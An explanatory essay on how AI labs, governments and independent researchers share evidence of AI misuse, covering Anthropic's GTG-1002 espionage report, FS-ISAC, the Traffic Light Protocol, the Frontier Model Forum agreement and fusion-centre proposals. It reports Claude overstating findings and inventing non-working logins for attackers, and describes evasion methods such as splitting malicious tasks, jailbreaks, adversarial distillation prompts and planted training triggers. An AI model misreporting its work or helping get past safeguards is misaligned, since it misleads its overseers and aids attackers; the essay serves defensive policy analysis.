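# Sharing evidence of AI misuse between labs, governments and independent researchers

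## What misuse evidence is, who holds it and who lacks it

People use AI models to run scams, break into computer networks, spread propaganda and build surveillance tools. Misuse evidence is the record of this activity. It consists of account data, conversations with the model, technical traces of attacks, descriptions of the methods used, and judgements about how much harm the AI added. AI companies hold most of it because the misuse passes through their systems. Intelligence agencies know who is behind some of the misuse. Safety researchers who work independently of companies and governments study how AI systems cause harm and how well safeguards work, but they see little of what either holds. They rely mostly on published threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they found and stopped.

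### The GTG-1002 report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a hacking operation that used Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology corporations, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while human operators picked the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including logins that did not work, so the operators had to check everything.

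Anthropic described each phase of the operation and its own response. Over ten days it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It did not publish the victims' names, the names of the attackers' tools, the prompts or the grounds for blaming China. It also left out indicators, which are technical traces such as a domain or a file hash that others can search for in their own systems. Anthropic said it based the 80 to 90 percent figure on tempo, request volumes and patterns of activity, but it did not give data that would let anyone else calculate it.

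Security researchers objected almost at once. Kevin Beaumont wrote that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. A specialist who writes as djnn, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, said that a threat report usually contains domains, file hashes, the attackers' tools and the addresses behind phishing emails. djnn found none of these in the report, and little that anyone could verify. Reports on this subject can include such indicators. As The Stack pointed out, the security firm Volexity had published some a month earlier in a report on another suspected Chinese group using language models.

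Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of scaring people to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Nothing in the report could prove or disprove that. Such accusations spread easily when readers can't check the facts and can only argue about motives.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. As evidence of a link to China, he mentioned infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with those of earlier state groups, a list of targets that suited the Ministry of State Security, and operators who kept office hours and took weekends off. He said there was more evidence that he could not disclose. He also said the operation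 still depended on people. They had to build the software framework that drove Claude, which was the hardest part of the whole system, and a human reviewed Claude's results before it went on to the next stage. He thought the work would have taken a team of about ten without AI.

Private sharing addresses Beaumont's complaint much better than Jen Easterly's. Easterly, a former director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often humans had to step in, or how reliable the output was. She wanted prompts, code samples and failures. A firm that privately receives a list of malicious domains can protect its network, but it still can't tell whether the 80 to 90 percent figure is right. That figure matters far more to a safety researcher than the domains do, and members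 of Klein's private circles can't test it unless they also share the prompts and failures.

### The layers of misuse evidence

Beaumont and Easterly were asking for different things, so it helps to divide misuse evidence into five kinds: account identity, transcripts, indicators, methods, and estimates of how much the AI helped. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, has examples of all five.

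**Account identity.** A lab knows what a user typed in at sign-up and what its servers log, such as email addresses, payment details, network addresses and hours of use. These records often don't identify the person using the account. One account in the September report belonged to a reseller passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. A hacktivist used stolen API keys (the credentials software uses to call a model) for a month, so the traffic appeared under the names of the keys' rightful owners. Labs therefore rely partly on outsiders. Anthropic tied one espionage case to Russia partly because its findings matched public reporting on a known group, and it found a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. Intelligence agencies may know things no company can see, such as who gave the orders. A safety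 researcher rarely needs a name. A consistent pseudonym would be enough to show whether people return after a ban, as the operator in one of Anthropic's biology cases did within days.

**Transcripts** contain the prompts, the model's answers and, where the model acts as an agent, the commands it ran. The lab normally has them, but some services run under "zero data retention" terms, and one platform in the September report used such a service to hide its content. Resellers sometimes save the conversations they relay and sell them, so copies may end up with people who shouldn't have them. Transcripts are the most informative evidence for research. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian actor, but that its safeguards were less consistent once the actor split the work into smaller pieces. A researcher would need the transcripts, not just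 this summary, to find the point where the refusals stopped and test whether other companies' models fail at the same point.

Transcripts can also reveal activity that took place outside the model. In a case OpenAI published in February 2026, the company had evidence of only one account, but the user had uploaded reports on a campaign against critics of China. According to CyberScoop, the campaign involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the operators used ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports. Transcripts are also the hardest layer of evidence to release, because people paste so much into these systems, including other people's personal data.

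**Indicators** are more widely held, since victims, security firms, governments and labs each collect their own. An outsider can confirm that an operation existed by looking for the same indicators elsewhere. They reveal almost nothing about what the model contributed, and they can quickly become outdated. For example, the Russian espionage group had AI agents monitor when a security product flagged its malware, then rework the malware until the product no longer flagged it.

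**Methods** are the layer labs publish most freely. Security professionals share a vocabulary for them in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the research organisation MITRE, and its companion ATLAS, which covers AI systems. Anthropic has also analysed summaries of the behaviour it saw on 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate the AI rather than in technical skill. Researchers can use a finding like that to build tests that resemble real misuse, but they can't easily check it because Anthropic wrote the summaries and holds the material behind them.

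**Estimates of how much the AI helped** are the layer of evidence that policy depends on most, and nobody holds the full evidence for them. Anthropic uses the word "uplift" for the harm people do with AI beyond what they would have done without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. No one observes the same attackers doing the same job unaided, so someone has to guess, as Klein did with his team of ten. In a case involving bird flu research, Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical and the uplift limited. That may well be right, but it is a company's opinion of its own product, and a company can have reasons to exaggerate a model's power as well as to play down its harm.

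Labs also lose sight of an operation once it leaves their platform. Anthropic says it can't see what happens to a propaganda campaign after it goes live, so it relies on public sources to find out. It then rates the campaign on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far content spreads. One French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Hardly anyone seems to have engaged with them, and Anthropic rated the campaign Category Two. But the scale measures reach, and a campaign can reach millions with very little help from AI. To estimate uplift properly, someone would have to compare the lab's transcripts with records from victims and social media platforms.

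### What labs publish now

The September 2026 report goes well beyond the GTG-1002 report. It runs to 154 pages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, and covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. It includes indicators for several cases and, according to the Associated Press, snippets of malicious code and prompts.

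[Correction: the label in that last marker is wrong and should be S17, as in WDBO.]

Anthropic now publishes some of what Beaumont and Easterly asked for, which suggests that at least part of its earlier silence was a choice. Distrust remains, however, and The National (2026) quoted an X user complaining that the company's latest claims, too, "cannot be verified".

In the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the institutions, countries, biological agents and research techniques because the people involved are working scientists whom it does not accuse of meaning harm. Anthropic describes all its cases as the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse, so readers cannot use them to work out how common any kind of misuse is.

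Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". When it found a network of fake dating apps, it told Apple and Google how the apps evaded store review, and told other AI labs how the operators were using those labs' models. It does not name independent safety researchers among the recipients. All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip about the Central African Republic, but in its account of that case Anthropic does not mention sharing any evidence in return.

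OpenAI publishes shorter reports, often on one or two operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) has separate sections on the actor, the AI activity, the non-AI activity and the impact, which at least keeps the model's part distinct from the rest. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation, and OpenAI says it gave the relevant authorities information on both, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that its view is partial, warning that threat activity rarely stays on one platform and may involve several AI models.

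Google sees more of the victims' side. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines what the company observes on its own model, Gemini, with its researchers' findings and the work of Mandiant, its incident response business. In one case the group found criminals with a working exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. The group did not think Gemini was involved, but the style of the code made it highly confident that some AI model was. Google had the code, but another company may have had the transcripts, or no lab did if the criminals ran the model on their own machines.

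### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body through which the largest US AI developers share safety information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse when they argue about who should see evidence of misuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of findings among several parties before anything in particular has gone wrong. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority that a defined event has happened, and is usually required by law. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it.

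In the GTG-1002 case, banning the accounts and warning the victims counts as response, and giving indicators to partners counts as sharing. Telling the authorities looked like reporting, although Anthropic did not describe it as a legal duty.

The differences matter because a rule that suits one activity can damage another. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will tell their peers about fewer worrying patterns if doing so triggers a duty to notify a regulator. This risk is especially high for near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and the Forum would leave them to voluntary channels. It also warns that vague definitions lead to too many trivial reports, that short deadlines lead to unreliable ones, and that an agency may have no one able to act on the reports it receives. The Forum's members are the companies such laws would bind, so they have an interest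 in keeping the duties narrow. Its concern about discouraging voluntary sharing is still reasonable, but it leaves open what happens to evidence that a company would rather not share.

There are roughly five views on sharing misuse evidence. Some people would keep it among AI companies, which can ban accounts and fix safeguards. Others would send it to a government hub that can combine labs' records with what intelligence agencies know. A third group wants a legal duty to report, because they doubt that labs will volunteer embarrassing cases. A fourth wants independent researchers to have access to the evidence itself, under vetting and conditions, so that someone without a stake in the answer can check the labs' claims. A fifth would have labs share less, or only in protected forms, because the records can expose users' private lives and help future attackers.

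## The case for sharing among AI companies only

The simplest argument for sharing misuse evidence only among AI companies is that they are best placed to act on it. When one company finds a prompt that gets past its safeguards, the same prompt may well work on other companies' models. Those companies can fix the weakness, search their own logs for the prompt and ban the accounts that used it. A university researcher can do none of this, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

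The Frontier Model Forum also argues that companies share this kind of material only while they trust each other, and stop once they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive edge. It thinks a narrow remit produces better exchanges, because such a remit brings together the teams that build the defences and gives them the details they need. With a vague remit, it argues, members send each other too many items without context, and important ones get lost because nobody is responsible for receiving them. The Forum's executive director made a similar case to a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), and advised lawmakers to strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones.

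The Forum describes sharing only among its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) as a first step, so the disagreement is partly about how long that step should last. It is also about whether such exchanges work because the group is small or because its rules are strict. Banks have much longer experience with such exchanges than AI companies do.

### How an ISAC works

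An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a membership body through which firms in one sector exchange threat information. The idea comes from a 1998 directive in which President Bill Clinton told officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to set up a private centre that would collect reports of attacks, remove sensitive details and pass on the results. The White House left the design to the companies, but it suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a model and wanted the centre to stay out of regulation and law enforcement. The centre would also compile baseline statistics and keep a library of past data.

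The directive described a single centre, but industries set up their own. The Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC) dates from 1999. Its members hold $100 trillion in assets in more than 75 countries, according to FS-ISAC's *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023).

FS-ISAC vets each bank that applies to join. The bank then accepts the operating rules, a subscriber agreement and a software licence, and pays annual dues. FS-ISAC bases the dues on the bank's exposure to cyber risk, using measures such as its assets and revenue.

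Suppose this bank finds that criminals are sending its staff fake invoices that install malware. It submits the details to FS-ISAC, anonymously if it wishes. FS-ISAC's analysts add context, as FS-ISAC's *Sharing Critical Cyber Intelligence Among Members* describes, and may draw on commercial and government sources. They then send members an alert that describes the threat, rates its severity and recommends what to do. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, the alert doesn't name the bank that supplied the information. Some members also take an automated feed, so their security software can start looking for the malware before anyone has read the alert. Analysts hold threat calls twice a month, and members can exchange information in private chat channels.

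FS-ISAC treats anonymity as essential to sharing. Its *CERES Operating Rules*, written for its separate forum for central banks and regulators, list anonymous submission among the "cornerstones of sharing". Members must be able to trust that what they submit won't help a competitor or be traced to them.

Bigger firms get more access to FS-ISAC, which has nine membership tiers. Firms in the lowest tier get one login to the intelligence platform, those in the highest get unlimited logins, and only firms in the top four can attend the monthly meeting of security chiefs. Still, small firms have had some access since early on. CU Times (2004), a credit union trade paper, reported that basic membership was free at the time and included critical alerts by email and an anonymous portal for reporting incidents. Paid packages then cost between $750 and $49,950 a year.

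The link to government was deliberately unequal. Under the 1998 directive, an FBI-run centre would clean up intelligence and police information and send it to the private sector. Companies could report to the centre through the ISAC or directly. By 2004 FS-ISAC members were receiving information from government and law enforcement, but no agency or regulator could look inside FS-ISAC. Regulators still did a lot to help it grow. By 2016 it had more than 7,000 members, over 3,200 of which had joined since January 2014. Its chief told CU Times (2016) that this was largely because the bodies supervising banks and credit unions had recommended membership.

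FS-ISAC therefore supports only part of the labs' case. Its example suggests that competitors will join a common system if regulators can't read what they submit and contracts bind everyone who can. Membership figures don't show how much each firm contributes. FS-ISAC also has 7,000 members, so it isn't an example of a small circle. It holds its most sensitive conversations in smaller groups of members, and an AI body could do the same.

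Anonymity would be harder for AI companies than for banks. An unattributed phishing email could have come from almost any of thousands of banks, but in a group of six AI companies, a transcript of someone using Claude to write malware probably came from Anthropic, and deleting the company's name won't hide that. A small group of labs therefore has to rely much more on contracts and personal trust.

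### The Traffic Light Protocol

Anyone who shares sensitive evidence needs a way to tell recipients who else may see it. Security teams do this with the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Version 2.0 has four labels, one of which, AMBER, has a stricter variant. The examples below are invented.

| Label | Who may have the information | Example from AI misuse |
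|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only. In a meeting, that means the people present. | On a call, one lab's investigator tells a counterpart at another lab which accounts a suspected state group is using, while both companies are still watching them. |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People inside the recipient's organisation who need to know. | A lab sends a working jailbreak, with the full prompt, that gets several companies' models to help with a dangerous pathogen. |
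| TLP:AMBER | People inside the organisation, and its clients, who need to know. | A lab sends a security firm the domains and file hashes from a ransomware operation, and the firm uses them to protect the hospitals it works for. |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels. | A lab describes how scammers split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests, without giving the prompts. |
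| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone. | A lab publishes a threat report on its website. |

"Clients" in the AMBER rule means people who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation, so a company that only pays to use a lab's chatbot wouldn't normally qualify. "Organisation" can include all the members of a sharing body, so a report marked AMBER+STRICT could in principle go to every member of an ISAC.

Whether independent researchers can receive GREEN material depends on how the sender defines "community". If the sender doesn't define it, recipients should assume it means the cybersecurity and defence community, which may not include a researcher who studies how language models refuse harmful requests. But a lab could define the community to include named safety researchers, and then send them GREEN material without changing the protocol.

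TLP has no legal force of its own. FIRST states that TLP is not a formal classification scheme, doesn't deal with licensing or encryption, and isn't meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. If a lab sends an AMBER report to a public agency, the label won't block a journalist's request for it, though some other law might. Sharing bodies make the labels binding by contract. FS-ISAC wrote TLP into its operating rules, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*, and into the *End User License Agreement* that members must follow to use its platform.

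The labels also control who sees information but not how recipients use it, which is a serious gap when the recipients are competitors. A lab that receives a rival's jailbreak under AMBER+STRICT has to keep it in-house, but the label doesn't stop its product team from studying the jailbreak for clues about how the rival's safeguards work.

Senders may also restrict information more than they need to. The sender picks the label, and recipients need explicit permission to share beyond it. Senders have a reason to be strict, because they may be blamed if something marked GREEN leaks but will rarely hear about it if a RED label keeps information from people it could have helped. Defaults can make this worse, as when CI-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol Designations* (2023), from an Australian sharing body, makes AMBER the default. Version 2.0 of the protocol also gives labels no expiry date, so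 an indicator can stay restricted long after attackers have stopped using it.

Senders can avoid some of this by splitting up what they send. The hackers' identities might need to be RED and the jailbreak AMBER+STRICT, while a description of the method could be GREEN. If the sender puts everything in one document under the strictest label, researchers don't get the part that was safe to share with them.

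### What the Forum's members agreed to share

The six members signed their agreement in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. It had also tried preliminary briefings based on members' publications, including OpenAI's threat reports and jailbreaks that Anthropic published, and had helped notify researchers at the other firms.

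The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about suspected actors, their ways of attacking and technical indicators.
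- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The categories cover the case of GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese group that used Claude to break into other organisations, well. Whatever method the group used to get Claude to cooperate would count as a vulnerability. The group's infrastructure would seem to fit under threats, and Claude's ability to do most of the tactical work under capabilities of concern.

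The Forum's agreement fits other kinds of misuse less well. Anthropic's September 2026 report also dealt with propaganda, surveillance and romance scams. A French advertising agency that filled fake news sites with articles has no obvious place in the agreement, since it neither attacked the model nor used an especially dangerous capability. The Forum says it aimed the agreement at major risks to public safety and national security, and left out problems that existing channels can handle. That is a reasonable way to keep the exchange manageable, but it probably excludes a large part of the evidence of misuse. Labs can still share such cases directly, as Anthropic did when it told other labs about a network of fake dating apps.

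Members also accept limits on what they do with the information, which is where the agreement goes further than TLP. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses:

- detecting threats
- monitoring systems for misuse
- preparing for incidents
- finding weaknesses in a company's own systems
- strengthening safeguards
- testing models
- developing models more safely
- safety research
- writing safety policies

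As an example of "developing models more safely", a company could take a jailbreak that another member shared, generate many variations on it and train its own model to resist them.

The list matters most for capabilities of concern. If one lab tells another that its model has become unexpectedly good at finding software flaws, it also gives a competitor commercial intelligence. The recipient is allowed to use this information to improve its tests or defences, but not to plan a rival product. The Forum doesn't explain how it would find out if a company broke this rule. Such misuse would be hard to spot from outside because the same people may work on both a model's safety and its performance.

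Participation in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is voluntary, and the Forum says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The agreement is separate from legal reporting duties, and the Forum said in a presentation at a government workshop in May 2026 that it has no role in mandatory incident reporting.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, gives the best public account of the first year. Members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to produce guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might write. In May, the Forum added that the shared information had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

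These results are plausible. A collection of jailbreaks is useful to any company that can run them against its own model, and the test datasets are a concrete product. But the Forum didn't publish how many items members shared, how many came from each company, how many of the jailbreaks worked on more than one model, or how long companies took to fix them. It also didn't describe any improvement in enough detail for an outsider to assess. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list that runs to the end of July 2026, includes no later account of results.

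### Sharing about copied models

The clearest sign that rival labs will use the channel came in April 2026, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) quoted people familiar with the matter as saying that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect companies in China that were copying their models.

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a cheaper "student" model on them. Labs routinely do this with their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* calls distillation "adversarial" when someone does it covertly, usually in breach of the teacher's terms of use. The most valuable material is the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, which companies normally hide from users. Copiers try to draw it out by asking the model to show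 its work on hard science problems, correct someone else's reasoning or explain exactly how it would grade an answer.

Distillation can transfer a model's skills without its safeguards. A student model trained on a lab's coding answers may become very good at coding while learning little about when to refuse. Meserole told Congress that foreign state hackers could use such models against the United States, and that if a developer releases one openly, anyone can misuse it without a company there to stop them.

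Sharing could help because distillation is hard to recognise. As the Frontier Model Forum admits, all of these methods have innocent uses. A teacher preparing an exam might also ask for worked solutions and a detailed marking scheme. One lab may see a few thousand such requests and suspect nothing. If it compares records with another lab and they find the same pattern from accounts with the same payment details, both have much better grounds for suspicion.

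Still, distillation is about the easiest test of cooperation that labs could face, because they are all potential victims, they all lose money, and none has to admit that its model helped hurt anybody. Their cooperation on it doesn't show whether a lab would be as open about a case in which its own safeguards failed badly. Even in this easy case, *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the US policy institute IAPS, describes industry's defences as necessary but insufficient and calls for government help.

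### A wider alternative

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a week-old group that Nvidia had brought together, published a draft for a broader system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). None of the five belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

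Under the draft, an organisation would confidentially report an AI security incident or near miss. The alliance would analyse the report, notify the organisations affected and look for recurring failures. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares this to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which helps the aviation industry learn from incidents through voluntary, confidential reports. Reviewers would examine the model and everything around it, including its tools, its monitoring and the people in charge of it.

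SAFE differs from the Forum's agreement in two ways. Its drafters want independent governance that includes people from across the AI field and leaves no single company in control of the findings. They also want to turn confidential reports into tests, detection rules and other tools that SAFE could publish. A small developer that had never submitted a report could then run the tests on its own system. The Forum has also produced test datasets, but says some of its material is too sensitive to release.

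The emphasis on near misses has support from outside the alliance. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said near-miss reports would be the most valuable (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Companies rarely publish anything when an AI agent tests a boundary and fails to get through, yet others running similar agents need to know about it. Krell also argued that the usual system for disclosing software flaws doesn't suit such cases, because there may be no single bug to fix.

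However, SAFE would cover only some evidence of misuse. It focuses mainly on AI systems that behave badly or that attackers compromise, so a criminal getting ordinary, competent help from a chatbot may not count as an incident. The exchange would also depend on the big labs choosing to submit their records, since they hold most of the transcripts. And it would have to earn the trust of a group much larger than the Forum's six members, including companies that differ in size and business model. Supporters of a narrow circle would expect firms to share less there.

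Nobody can yet say whether they are right. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) listed SAFE among the alliance's active projects in September 2026, but SAFE has no record of exchanges to compare with the Forum's.

### The people outside the circle

The main objection to a labs-only arrangement is that it leaves out people who need the evidence. A start-up whose model is vulnerable to a known jailbreak may not hear about it until attackers use it. Late warning is worse for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these developers can't recall or patch the copies people have already downloaded.

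Sharing only among companies leaves independent researchers without the evidence they need to test what the labs say about misuse and safeguards. Under the current agreement, the companies that supply the evidence also judge what it means and whether sharing it helped. Even if every member is honest, all six could make the same mistake, such as testing safeguards only against the kinds of jailbreak they already know.

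The Forum answers that it has to start somewhere, and that it began with the companies at the frontier because they are building the technical defences. It also argues that a narrow scope helps to keep companies taking part, but that is a reason to limit what members exchange, not how many members there are. Limiting membership to six companies was reasonable for the first year but gets harder to defend with time, especially as FS-ISAC gave small institutions free basic alerts without admitting them to every discussion. The Forum could similarly warn small developers that a type of attack works and give them a way to test for it, while keeping the most dangerous prompts among its members.

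In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said it would try voluntary sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. It also intends to set up further channels with governments and other "relevant stakeholders" as needed, and to distribute some of the tools that are too sensitive to publish. Researchers could benefit most from those tools, since a restricted set of real jailbreaks would let them test safeguards without seeing any user's account. But the Forum has given no date for including researchers.

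Three of the same companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hope to launch a separate body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for reporting safety incidents and certify outside auditors. The labs first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled, and the new body would operate without it. Certified auditors could in principle check the Forum's results, if they had access to the records and permission to publish what they found. Nobody has yet set out what powers the authority would have to enforce its standards.

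The Forum could make its results easier to check without waiting for auditors. Each year, it could publish the number of jailbreaks members shared, the percentage that worked on more than one company's models and the typical time to a fix, without revealing any prompts or naming the companies that were slow. In 1998, the White House wanted the first ISAC to produce similar baseline statistics. The Forum's figures wouldn't let a researcher verify an individual case, but they would show whether the exchange was finding weaknesses that the labs had in common.

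## The case for a government hub

Even if AI companies shared everything they knew with each other, they often wouldn't know who was misusing their models. Suppose a lab notices an account asking detailed questions about growing a dangerous virus. The questions could pass for a graduate student's coursework, so the lab does nothing. An intelligence agency knows that the account's email address belongs to a front company for a foreign weapons programme, but doesn't know that anyone there uses a chatbot. With only part of the evidence, neither has a reason to contact the other.

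Supporters of a government hub want one place to combine labs' evidence of misuse with what intelligence agencies know. They think a state has to run it, because intelligence agencies won't share secrets with an industry group. A state can also do more with the evidence. A lab can ban an account, but its owner can open another the next day, while a government can arrest people, impose sanctions or warn the target of an attack. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Attorney General in June 2026 to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

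### Hersman's fusion centre

Rebecca Hersman sets out the most detailed plan for a hub in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). Hersman studies national security risks at GovAI, a research organisation, and used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. She proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" that would combine information from many sources.

Hersman builds her case on a dispute in June 2026. On 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5, a model that is very good at hacking, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak that didn't defeat the safeguards in general. It restored access at the end of the month after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman calls the affair a "pickup game", in which officials and executives made up the rules as they went because they had no agreed facts and no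 routine way to establish them.

The dates support her. Trump's order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for examining powerful models before release. The withdrawal came ten days later, so the government acted before the framework was due.

It's less clear that shared facts would have prevented the withdrawal. Testers from both sides could have run the jailbreak together and agreed on which dangerous requests it unlocked, but they might still have disagreed about whether that was serious enough to withdraw a model and who should decide. By Hersman's account, the dispute was also about a weakness in the models, not a case of someone misusing them, so it supports joint testing more than pooling misuse evidence.

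In Hersman's plan, companies and government would jointly govern the centre. Labs would send in high-risk prompts and the models' answers, patterns of suspicious behaviour, findings about what their models can do, and signs of foreign misuse. Agencies would tell labs what they know about attackers, so that labs could design safeguards against actual threats and not just theoretical ones. The centre's staff would also test models against classified information and pass on warnings in a crisis.

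Hersman would start with biology. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and agencies already have channels for discussing them, at least when the material isn't secret. Biological attacks are rare, and she says no such channels exist for them. She points to a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, but notes that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

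Hersman's best reason for involving the government is that export control laws restrict who may receive information that could help someone build weapons. A lab that discovers its model can give such help may risk civil or even criminal penalties if it shares the details, so its safest course is to keep quiet. Only a government can exempt companies from those laws, and Hersman thinks it may need new legislation to do so. She also suggests that the centre could reduce antitrust problems by pooling companies' anonymised data itself, so that competitors don't exchange records directly.

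Two parts of the design conflict with its purpose. First, Hersman would keep identifiable user logs out of the centre to protect privacy, but in the example of the front company, the email address is what connects the lab's evidence to the agency's. Without it, analysts would have to match cases by behaviour or technical traces, which is slower and less certain. An agency could instead give a suspicious address to a lab employee with a security clearance, who would search the lab's records and report back only if there was a match. Hersman doesn't describe such a procedure, and it would need strict limits on what agencies could ask for.

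Second, she wants firewalls so that nobody can use the shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement. That would reassure labs, but if the rule also protected their users, the centre couldn't tell the police about a criminal it had identified. The state's power to act is a large part of the argument for a state hub, so the firewall would have to stop officials from punishing a lab for what it shared while still letting them pursue the people who misused its model.

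Hersman summarises related proposals from other policy researchers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wants the government to name a single "federal fusion point for AI risk information". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that agencies should share national security intelligence with frontier developers. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommends expanding information sharing with the AI industry. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up an ISAC in which frontier developers and security agencies would exchange intelligence. They worry mainly about attackers who secretly tamper with a model, for example by planting a hidden trigger in its training data.

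These proposals show that the idea is popular among people who study AI and national security. Nobody has yet run a centre like this for AI, so the proposals can't establish that it works.

### What the US government has built

The US government has started or planned several bodies that would do parts of this work. The table compares them with Hersman's proposal.

| Body | Who takes part | Subject | Direction of flow | Status |
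|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | AI companies and federal agencies, led by DHS | Threats involving AI, including malware, phishing and weaknesses in models | Among companies, and between them and government | Draft memo with no launch date in February 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, other agencies, infrastructure companies, open-source groups and the AI industry | Flaws in software | Reports in; priorities and patches out | Launched July 2026 |
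| Super Intelligence Force | Senior officials, who consult companies and other groups | AI policy, and incidents at AI labs | Mostly from labs to government | First official meeting October 2026; reporting system in design |
| AI Threat Fusion Center | Intelligence agencies, other officials and frontier labs | Classified threats, starting with biology | Both ways | Proposal only |

The AI-ISAC is the oldest of these plans. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DHS to create it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models, and the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, and it would help agencies warn businesses quickly about new threats. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the cybersecurity agency, still could not give a launch date.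 In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" and said officials were looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership.

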